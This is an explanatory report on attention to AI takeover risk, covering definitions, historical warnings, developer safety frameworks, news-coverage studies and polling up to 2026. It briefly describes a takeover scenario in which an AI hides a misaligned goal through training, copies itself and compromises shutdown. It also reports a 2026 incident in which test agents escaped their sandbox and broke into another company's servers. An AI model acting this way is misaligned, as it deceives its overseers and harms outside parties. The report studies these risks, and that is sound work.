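# Attention to AI takeover risk and its effect on AI developers

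## What an AI takeover is, and what counts as attention to it

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over decisive resources or institutions, such as money, armies, power grids or governments, and humans cannot take that control back. This has not happened. Some researchers think it could happen within decades, while others call the idea absurd. In the 2020s, the subject spread from specialist books and films to newspapers, opinion polls and the published safety rules of the companies that build the most capable AI.

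Most people who warn of a takeover hope that the warning will help prevent one. For that to work, people have to hear the warning and believe it, someone has to put pressure on the companies, and the companies have to do something they would not otherwise have done. Any of those steps can fail, and warnings could also backfire. The companies might have been just as careful or careless without any warnings.

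### Takeover, extinction, misuse and job loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases in which AI makes the world too complicated for people to steer. The definition above is wider than his in one respect. It depends on who ends up in control and whether humans can reverse that, so a slow and permanent handover to AI counts even if no system seized power. A coup by generals with AI weapons still does not count, because humans hold power at the end.

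The loss to humans in a takeover is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation but might still be quite comfortable. He distinguishes this from domination, where AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, where people lose the ability to feed and house themselves and build decent lives.

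Humanity could survive a takeover, so extinction needs a separate term. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which they note is compatible with survival and even prosperity. Bales argues that a takeover could make extinction more likely, because many decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and a takeover would remove that protection. But extinction can also happen without a takeover, for example if a terrorist uses AI to design a virus. The usual umbrella term is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover is one way either could happen.

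The virus is a case of misuse, in which the AI system may work exactly as its operator wants. Preventing misuse is largely a matter of controlling who gets access to what, while preventing a takeover depends much more on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and on being able to stop a system that does not. Job loss also differs from a takeover, because millions of people could lose their work to AI while voters, courts and parliaments kept all their current powers.

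Polls and news studies often merge these things, and so do experts. The statement that hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed in May 2023 mentioned "the risk of extinction from AI" but not takeover, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer feared an AI seizing power or a person using AI to make a virus. "Loss of control", the phrase that companies and governments tend to prefer, is also ambiguous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies it to dependence on automation, an individual who deliberately unleashes a powerful system, and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control rarely define control. They distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to set goals and reach them, and by their definition the potential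 for a loss of control is not new and does not depend on superhuman AI. A poll respondent who fears "losing control of AI" may be thinking of a takeover, but she may also be thinking of losing her job or of how much her son uses his phone.

### The sudden version and the gradual version

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a takeover. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) AI systems may try to gain control, and people have an incentive to give it to them because doing so cuts costs and wins market share. The sudden takeover scenario relies mainly on AI systems seeking control, and the gradual scenario on people handing it over.

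In the sudden version, developers train a system that chooses actions to promote a goal, and that goal turns out to differ from the one they intended. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a sufficiently capable system could behave well throughout training, and that by the time anyone discovered the deception, it might have copied itself widely and compromised the means of shutting it down. Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on AI, has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while his two co-winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he finds the case for expecting the most radical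 kinds of disempowerment still speculative, because they would require AI to become extremely powerful.

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which reserves the word "takeover" for the abrupt kind, starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as consumers over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that do not, and the winners spend some of their money on shaping policy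 and public opinion. People might still stay rich in absolute terms, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an eventual point at which switching the machines off would cut off everyone's livelihood. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI is not in itself a permanent loss of control, as long as people keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

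In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar line between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk, though her accumulative risk ends with society collapsing under many smaller harms, whether or not AI systems are in control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both contain feedback that makes things worse and none that holds them back, as if people would watch the whole process without organising against it. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because the pressures on one part of society spill over into the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to sway the governments and the public opinion that might have stopped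 them. Still, Jedlička's objection shows what attention would have to do, which is lead people to organise against a takeover. They could have years of visible damage to react to if the takeover were gradual, though perhaps no single event that prompts them to act, whereas they would have to react to a sudden takeover before there was much damage to see.

### Warnings before 2015

The idea is older than the computer. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the inventor refuses to build his creature a mate because he fears their offspring would endanger the human species. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in an 1863 essay that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and the people of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) ban machinery to be safe. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers kill most of humanity. The mathematician Alan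 Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 radio talk when he said that people should expect machines "to take control", though scholars still disagree about how serious he was. Wiener (1960) gave a serious warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and argued that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only when it was too late to stop it. He also complained that many people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine can produce only what people put into it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Neither Good nor the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who occasionally voiced the same worry,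 called for action. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote an influential essay in 2000 that named superintelligent robots among the dangers to human survival. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) later treated the subject at book length.

### Coverage, salience and agreement

Wiener complained that people had heard the prediction and did not believe it. The word "attention" does not distinguish that problem from people never having heard the prediction, or from their believing it but having other things to worry about. Coverage is how much the news media publish on a subject, as a count of items or as a share of all items. Salience is how high the subject ranks among a person's or institution's concerns. Agreement is whether they think the risk is real.

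Suppose a country's newspapers print 40 articles on AI takeover in March. In April a famous director releases a film about an AI takeover, and the newspapers print 400. A polling firm interviews 1,000 adults each month. In both months, 10 respondents name AI as the most important problem facing the country, and 520 say AI systems could one day escape human control for good. Coverage has risen tenfold, but salience and agreement have not changed. A commentator who saw only the article counts would wrongly report a surge in public concern.

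Agreement can also rise by itself, when more people tell pollsters that AI takeover is a risk but keep voting on other issues, such as rents. This may be the most deceptive pattern for anyone who hopes that warnings will change what companies do, because a large majority puts little pressure on anyone if its members would give up nothing over the issue.

It also matters whose attention has changed, because a hundred worried engineers at the right company may matter more than a million worried readers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes takeover risk as getting more attention but still being much more neglected than it should be. This could be true of newspapers but not of research budgets, or the reverse.

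### Who the developers are and what they decide

The developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the leaders and staff who decide how to train them. In 2026 the companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and several companies in China. Thousands of other firms build products on these companies' models but have little influence over how capable the models become.

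A developer decides whether to train a more capable model, how fast to go, and what safeguards to use. If it declines to train one, a competitor may do so anyway, so the effect of one company's restraint depends on the others. Deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up is called pacing. Choosing safeguards means deciding how much testing to do, what a system may connect to, who monitors it, and what result would make the company stop. Many developers publish such rules in a safety framework, which states the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's framework treats the ability to do AI research autonomously and the ability to notice when someone is testing or monitoring the model as warning signs. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that could undermine human control,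 and xAI's lists loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk, along with malicious use.

Developers also decide whether to release a model to outsiders, to which of them, and in what form. A model that is held back can still do harm while it is on the company's own computers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible and said so. Such disclosures matter because outsiders have less information for deciding how worried to be when developers keep quiet about incidents and test results.

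### From a warning to a change in the risk

The full chain starts with a warning. Some of the people who hear it change what they believe or how much they care. Some of those people can put pressure on developers, as voters, legislators, customers, investors, employees or graduates the companies want to hire. Under that pressure, a developer changes how it trains, tests or releases its models, or what it discloses. That change makes a takeover less likely, makes it more likely, or has no effect on its probability.

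A chief executive who reads a warning about AI takeover and finds it convincing can act on it without any public outcry. But an investor or a defence minister who hears that AI could seize control of the world may conclude only that it will be enormously powerful.

Jedlička gives the fullest argument that such reactions have effects of their own. He uses "social singularity" for a break in how society behaves that comes from people expecting a technological threshold, whether or not anyone reaches it. He supports this mostly with sociological theory and with analogies from the history of technology, which he offers as aids to thought. These make it plausible that expectations of AI will have large effects, but they do not settle whether those effects include making developers more careful. Each link needs its own evidence, because a survey in which warnings change people's minds does not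 show that warnings change company decisions, and a company's new safety rule may leave the risk unchanged.

A correlation between press coverage of AI takeover and delayed model releases is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that the coverage caused the delays. Suppose a developer trains a much more capable model in each of two quarters out of eight. In those two quarters, newspapers print 300 articles on takeover instead of the usual 100, because the new model is news, and the developer's own testers find alarming behaviour and hold up the release. Articles and delays would match perfectly, but the delays would have fallen in the same two quarters even if newspapers had printed nothing. A serious incident can also cause both coverage and a response from developers. The break-in at Hugging Face gave reporters a story and gave OpenAI's engineers a security problem that they would have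 had without the coverage. Delays can also cause coverage, because a company's decision to postpone a model is news.

A common cause can hide a real effect as well as create the appearance of one. More capable models bring in more revenue and intensify competition, and both push developers to hurry. If these pressures reduced developers' caution much more than publicity increased it, attention would rise as caution fell, and publicity would look useless even though it was helping.

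Useful evidence comes from attention that arises for reasons unrelated to the models, such as a film's release date or a publisher's schedule, and from comparing developers that have similar models but face different laws, staff and investors. Internal documents can record a company's reasons when it makes a decision, though a company with a late product has an obvious motive to attribute the delay to ethical concerns. Experiments give the clearest evidence, because researchers can show a warning to randomly chosen people and withhold it from others. But they mostly test how warnings affect beliefs, since no one can randomly expose some AI developers to public alarm and not others.

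## How news coverage of AI takeover has changed

Newspapers publish far more about AI escaping human control than they did in the 1980s, but they also publish far more about AI in general, and loss of control is still a small part of that coverage. In the largest international sample, covering 2022 to 2024, about 3% of the articles on AI mentioned an existential threat. Most of the others reported no harm from AI.

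### How researchers measure coverage

The result of a count depends first on which outlets it includes. Researchers often use the New York Times because it has a long, searchable archive. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, complained that the Times dominated the data in several of the largest earlier studies, although most people get their news from free websites. Paywalls can distort a sample in the opposite direction, because software that downloads articles in bulk usually can't get past them.

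Counts of news coverage also depend on the search terms. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for items containing both "existential risk" and AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, and the earliest in a British newspaper dated from 2007. Her search would probably have missed a 1990s story about robots turning on their makers, because it was unlikely to use the phrase. It could also have included an article that called climate change an existential risk and mentioned AI only in its last paragraph.

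Someone then has to decide what each article is about. Human readers can recognise a takeover under any name, but they are slow and they disagree. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) hired three online workers to label each paragraph, and checked the labels for one subject, military uses of AI. When they accepted a paragraph based on one worker's label, about one in five of the accepted paragraphs did not belong. Requiring two workers to agree removed these errors but also excluded 41% of the paragraphs that did belong. They chose to accept one worker's label because some subjects, including loss of control, came up so rarely that they did not want to miss any mentions. Some of the mentions of loss of control they counted were therefore probably mistakes.

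Software can process a whole archive by grouping articles that share vocabulary, looking for words on a list, or using a language model to sort articles into categories. These methods are quick, but they can miss a subject entirely if nobody put it on the list.

Finally, a researcher can report the number of articles that discuss a takeover or their share of all articles about AI. Suppose the newspapers in a database publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 60 discuss a takeover. Five years later they publish 20,000, and 600 discuss a takeover. The count has risen tenfold while the share has halved, from 6% to 3%, so one researcher could correctly report a surge and another a decline. The count is better for estimating how many people have come across the idea, and the share for judging what journalists think is important about AI.

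### Before ChatGPT

When Wiener warned in 1960 that people might not stop a fast machine in time, the New York Times hardly covered AI. Fast and Horvitz searched the paper's article summaries from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first in 1977. For January 1986 to May 2016, they had the full text of more than 3 million articles and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

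The loss-of-control label covered humans losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet, the murderous network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. That is close to what this report calls a takeover. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. The number of AI articles also multiplied after 2009, so the number of mentions must have risen even faster than the share. But there were only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year. A handful of columns about one film could have changed the trend. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period.

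Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend was limited to one newspaper by training a program on their labelled paragraphs and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts about losing control of AI followed a similar path. We can't tell from this whether Reddit users took the idea from the press or whether both were reacting to the same films and research.

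*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that five newspapers covered AI most often as a business story. Three graduate students coded a sample of 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post. Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, and threats from AI were the main topic of 34, or 8.5%. The threat topic appeared more often in 2018 than in any earlier year, but the sample has too few articles from the early years for a good comparison, with only four from 2009.

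Chuan and colleagues also scored how specific each article was about the risks it raised. Journalists were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, but vaguer about runaway machines and threats to human existence. Someone could have read several articles about these last two risks and learned that intelligent people were worried, but not what they expected to happen.

The next analysis, by period covered, is much larger but contains almost nothing about takeover. It covers 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. Software sorted the articles into 14 clusters by vocabulary, and a word list was used to identify four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four, and the tone grew more critical over the decade. No cluster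 or term on the word list was about losing control of AI. The four outlets may still have covered the subject, since the method wasn't designed to detect it.

The number of articles in that sample peaked in 2018 and then fell. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal articles that a database had filed under AI, and found a peak in 2019. The difference presumably comes from the outlets and the search method. In both counts, coverage of AI was declining at the start of the 2020s.

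Vicsek and colleagues then examined one quiet year, from July 2021 to June 2022, which ended five months before ChatGPT's release. Graduate students hand-coded the 208 articles in the three newspapers that had AI as their central topic. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work very well. Another 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and when they did, someone was often mocking them. The newspapers mostly wrote about AI as an everyday technology with present benefits and drawbacks.

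### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, for the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their final collection contained 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it, a little over sixfold, although they describe the increase as tenfold in their abstract.

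Even sixfold may be too high. The search terms included "ChatGPT", which would match no articles from before the product existed, and the articles were gathered through Google, which may favour recent pages. Still, it would take a very large bias to produce an increase of that size if coverage had not really grown.

The tone changed as well. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were similar.

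Much of this was about fraud, fake images and cheating in exams. But the share of danger-related sentences that were about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. Since the total volume grew more than sixfold, the number of such sentences must have risen more than tenfold. The category is broader than takeover, since a sentence about "the dangers of AI" could refer to almost any harm.

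An international sample gives a better idea of how existential risk compares with other worries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles on AI from news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to list the negative effects in each article and sort them into categories. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles, which they used as the base for these shares:

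| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential risk category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. It includes human extinction, loss of control, AI systems that work against human interests, and wars that result from losing control, so articles specifically about takeover must be fewer. The ranking covers only six of the study's twelve categories, because Allaham and colleagues kept only those in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the items that human coders had put there. The model's agreement with the coders was only moderate overall, and paywalls and dead links kept about three-quarters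 of the articles out of the sample.

Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles against 6.8%. The same researchers compared left- and right-leaning American outlets more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The paper's sample spans six countries, but the political comparison uses only the 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. The classification it uses has no separate category for existential risk, so a system that exterminates humanity falls under safety, failures and limitations, along with one that is not robust enough for its job.

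Within that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that did not work properly, such as a chatbot whose guardrails broke easily, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues gave examples of this contrast but did not count how many articles fit it. The outlets they rated as right-leaning, as opposed to right of centre, supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460. The main worry in those outlets was misuse, the subject of about 43% of their articles, which often meant using AI to push left-wing opinions. These findings do not show that American conservatives had adopted takeover as their issue.

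The 8.5% figure for American newspapers in the 2010s and the 2.8% figure for worldwide coverage measure different things, so they don't show that takeover has shrunk as a part of AI coverage. The first counts articles whose main topic was any sort of threat, and the second counts articles that mentioned an existential one, in different outlets and by a different method. The comparisons that use the same method throughout all show an increase. In the New York Times, the share of articles about loss of control more than tripled over thirty years. In the five American newspapers, the threat topic reached its highest level in 2018. On the free news sites, vague threats made up a larger share of danger-related sentences after ChatGPT's release. All three comparisons rest on small numbers of articles or sentences, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

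### What set off the peaks

A film, a book and several famous men were the main causes of news coverage of AI takeover in 2014 and 2015. The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which a scientist's mind is uploaded to a computer, came out in spring 2014. It prompted the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues to write in the Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared the same year, and Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. This kept AI's dangers in the papers, although a weapon that obeys its owner is a different problem from a takeover. Nerlich found that the British press mentioned Musk much more often from 2015 onwards.

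This peak barely shows in the counts. AI coverage in the three American dailies was still minimal in 2015, and the sustained rise in Nerlich's search begins around 2017. The peak was prominent because a few very well-known people made a striking claim when newspapers wrote little about AI at all. Since a film helped set it off, it depended less than the later peaks on what AI systems could do at the time. But neural networks were improving quickly in the same years, and Hawking and Musk might well have spoken up without the film.

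By the spring of 2023 the technology itself was news. In March, a few months after ChatGPT's release, more than a thousand researchers, executives and public figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the risks of the technology he had helped to invent. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About a week later many British newspapers reported that an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. Nerlich found a cartoon about this warning in which a man in a pub is relieved that he can stop worrying about climate change.

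ChatGPT explains much of the volume of coverage at this peak, and the March letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement explain why so much of it was about extinction. These causes are hard to separate because Hinton and the signatories were also responding to what the new systems could do. The articles collected by Ryazanov and colleagues are of limited help here because the collection ends on 31 May 2023. It covers the letter and the resignation but includes at most two days of reaction to the statement.

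Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch, roughly in step with the number of articles, according to Google Trends figures for October 2021 to October 2023 that Ryazanov and colleagues reproduced. The figures don't show what people were worried about. Many were presumably looking for the chatbot so that they could use it, and some of them may never have heard of AI takeover.

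Coverage appears to have peaked a third time in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. The break-in let reporters write about a real, if limited, loss of control instead of a prediction. The counts described here don't show how large this peak was compared with 2023, because the latest of them ends in 2024. Repeating Nerlich's search would help, but it could easily miss the change because journalists describing an actual break-in have less need of the phrase "existential risk". A fair comparison would also need to include words such as "rogue" and "escaped", and someone would need to read a sample of the results to exclude unrelated stories, such as those about escaped prisoners.

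### The dispute over hype and alarm

Academics who study journalism disagree about whether the press has been promoting AI or scaring people about it. Nielsen makes the case that it has mostly been promoting AI in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written when he was director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. He cites the institute's 2018 research on the British press, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Research on Canada had similar findings, and a review of 30 published studies found largely positive evaluations of AI.

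American newspapers relied on industry in much the same way. Chuan and colleagues found people from companies quoted in 65% of their articles and scientists in 29%. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles were mainly favourable when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% when nobody quoted did. This may partly reflect which stories reporters choose, since a reporter covering a product launch will contact the company and one covering a scandal will contact its critics. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

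People in the technology industry often take the opposite view. Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain privately of relentlessly negative coverage, obsessed with killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls this an "AI panic". In her view, journalists give prominence to claims about future extinction because frightening stories sell, and this diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental cost of AI. Experiments on readers could test whether worry about one danger crowds out worry about another. Her description of what newspapers print fits the spring of 2023 much better than the decade before it. Nielsen concedes that most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI, and that early work on British headlines about generative AI found warnings of imminent danger alongside the promises.

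The two sides are also measuring different things. If 3% of AI articles mention an existential threat, the subject is a small part of AI coverage overall. But those articles might include most of the front-page stories, and a front-page story on extinction reaches more people than fifty short items about accounting software. None of these content analyses weights articles by position or readership, so they don't show how much alarm a typical reader encountered.

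Coverage can be both industry-led and alarmist. An article about the statement on extinction that quoted only the executives who signed it would have been both industry-led and frightening. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2009, when the New York Times ran a front-page story about AI researchers debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who later counted such articles, co-chaired the panel that held the debate. Much of the press coverage of takeover starts as a warning from someone inside the field. This makes it difficult to treat coverage as an outside influence on developers, because the same people may be talking to reporters and to their own colleagues.

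Others object to the word "hype", or at least to how people use it. Vicsek and colleagues count a period as hype only if coverage is increasing and its language is extravagant. The year before ChatGPT doesn't meet that definition, because disappointment with AI was more common than extravagant promises. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, keep the word but want researchers to stop dismissing hype as a fad, because it directs attention and resources. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue, traces hype to the practices of newsrooms and digital platforms as well as to the promises of technology companies.

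João Magalhães and Rik Smit propose describing news coverage of AI as "technological drama" rather than "hype". They studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release about their article, they found less cheerleading than critics of the coverage usually suggest, and a lot of conflict between governments, companies, experts and citizens. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three papers, as was the assumption that AI was inevitable, even if its consequences were unknown.

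Magalhães thinks that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology. For warnings about takeover, the assumption may matter more than whether the tone was cheerful or gloomy. A reader who reads that AI could end in catastrophe and that nobody can stop it has reason to worry, but little reason to demand that a company slow down.

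## What the public believes, and what warnings do to those beliefs

In April 2023, 46% of American adults said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later the figure was 45%, after falling ten points and recovering. Polls found a lot of worry in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and a series of warnings from inside the industry. But the most striking figures come from single polls, which can't show how much of the worry was new.

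### The same question over three years

Since April 2023, the polling firm YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, and YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give the later ones.

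| Date of interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | not given |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

The last two polls have margins of error of about four points, so the change from 43% to 45% could be chance. The fall to 36% and the recovery afterwards are too large to be chance.

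The first reading came less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training. Concern fell as that news faded, which is what we would expect if press coverage were driving the answers. Press coverage explains the recovery in concern less well, because most of it happened in the first half of 2025, between the press peaks of 2023 and 2026. In roughly the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% to 47%. Some people who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction may only have been expressing a growing dislike of AI.

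YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, despite three years of warnings. One possible explanation is Donald Trump, who has played down the danger and wants AI to develop fast. Both his supporters and his opponents may be forming their views in response to his. But liberals may also have come to distrust technology companies for other reasons, and two polls three years apart aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

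The partisan split looks wider or narrower depending on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, on a question that covered every kind of risk. When Politico asked that same month specifically about AI destroying humanity, the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Trump voters was only ten points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views on AI do not closely follow partisanship.

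Other repeated poll questions are about AI in general, and most of them show attitudes worsening well before September 2026. TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) recorded two years of improving attitudes followed by a decline in 2026, so the pollsters disagree on when the decline began.

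Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents called the effect negative, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest figure so far, but it was only three points above August's. The poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points either way, so the rise could easily be chance.

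In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of prominent warnings.

### The polls of September 2026

Early in September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Four American polls followed that month within a two-week span.

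Public First, a London research firm, interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The margin of error was 2.2 points. When asked about AI development, 48% chose the view that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 22% did not know.

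Public First also polled people in five other countries. 72news.ru's Russian summary, *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France and 45.1% for Germany. It presents these as shares of people who see a risk, but its American figure is 47.7%, so they are almost certainly the shares who favour a pause. If so, Americans are not unusual in their support for one. Spain was the exception, with 39.8% in favour of carrying on.

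CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Their question came closer to takeover than the others because it asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most respondents worried that this would happen, and a larger share worried about misuse, in which people use AI to harm others.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended two days later, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

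In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults interviewed between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, and CBS News had earlier found the same ranking.

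Quinnipiac's polls also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September 2026, after the break-in and the warnings. That summer's news may have changed people's view of the distant future, but it doesn't seem to have made them more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

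### Why the figures differ so much

YouGov's 45% from the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% from the autumn come from different questions, so the gap between them is not evidence of a sharp rise in fear. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat to human survival. Someone can think AI poses a threat without expecting it to kill everyone.

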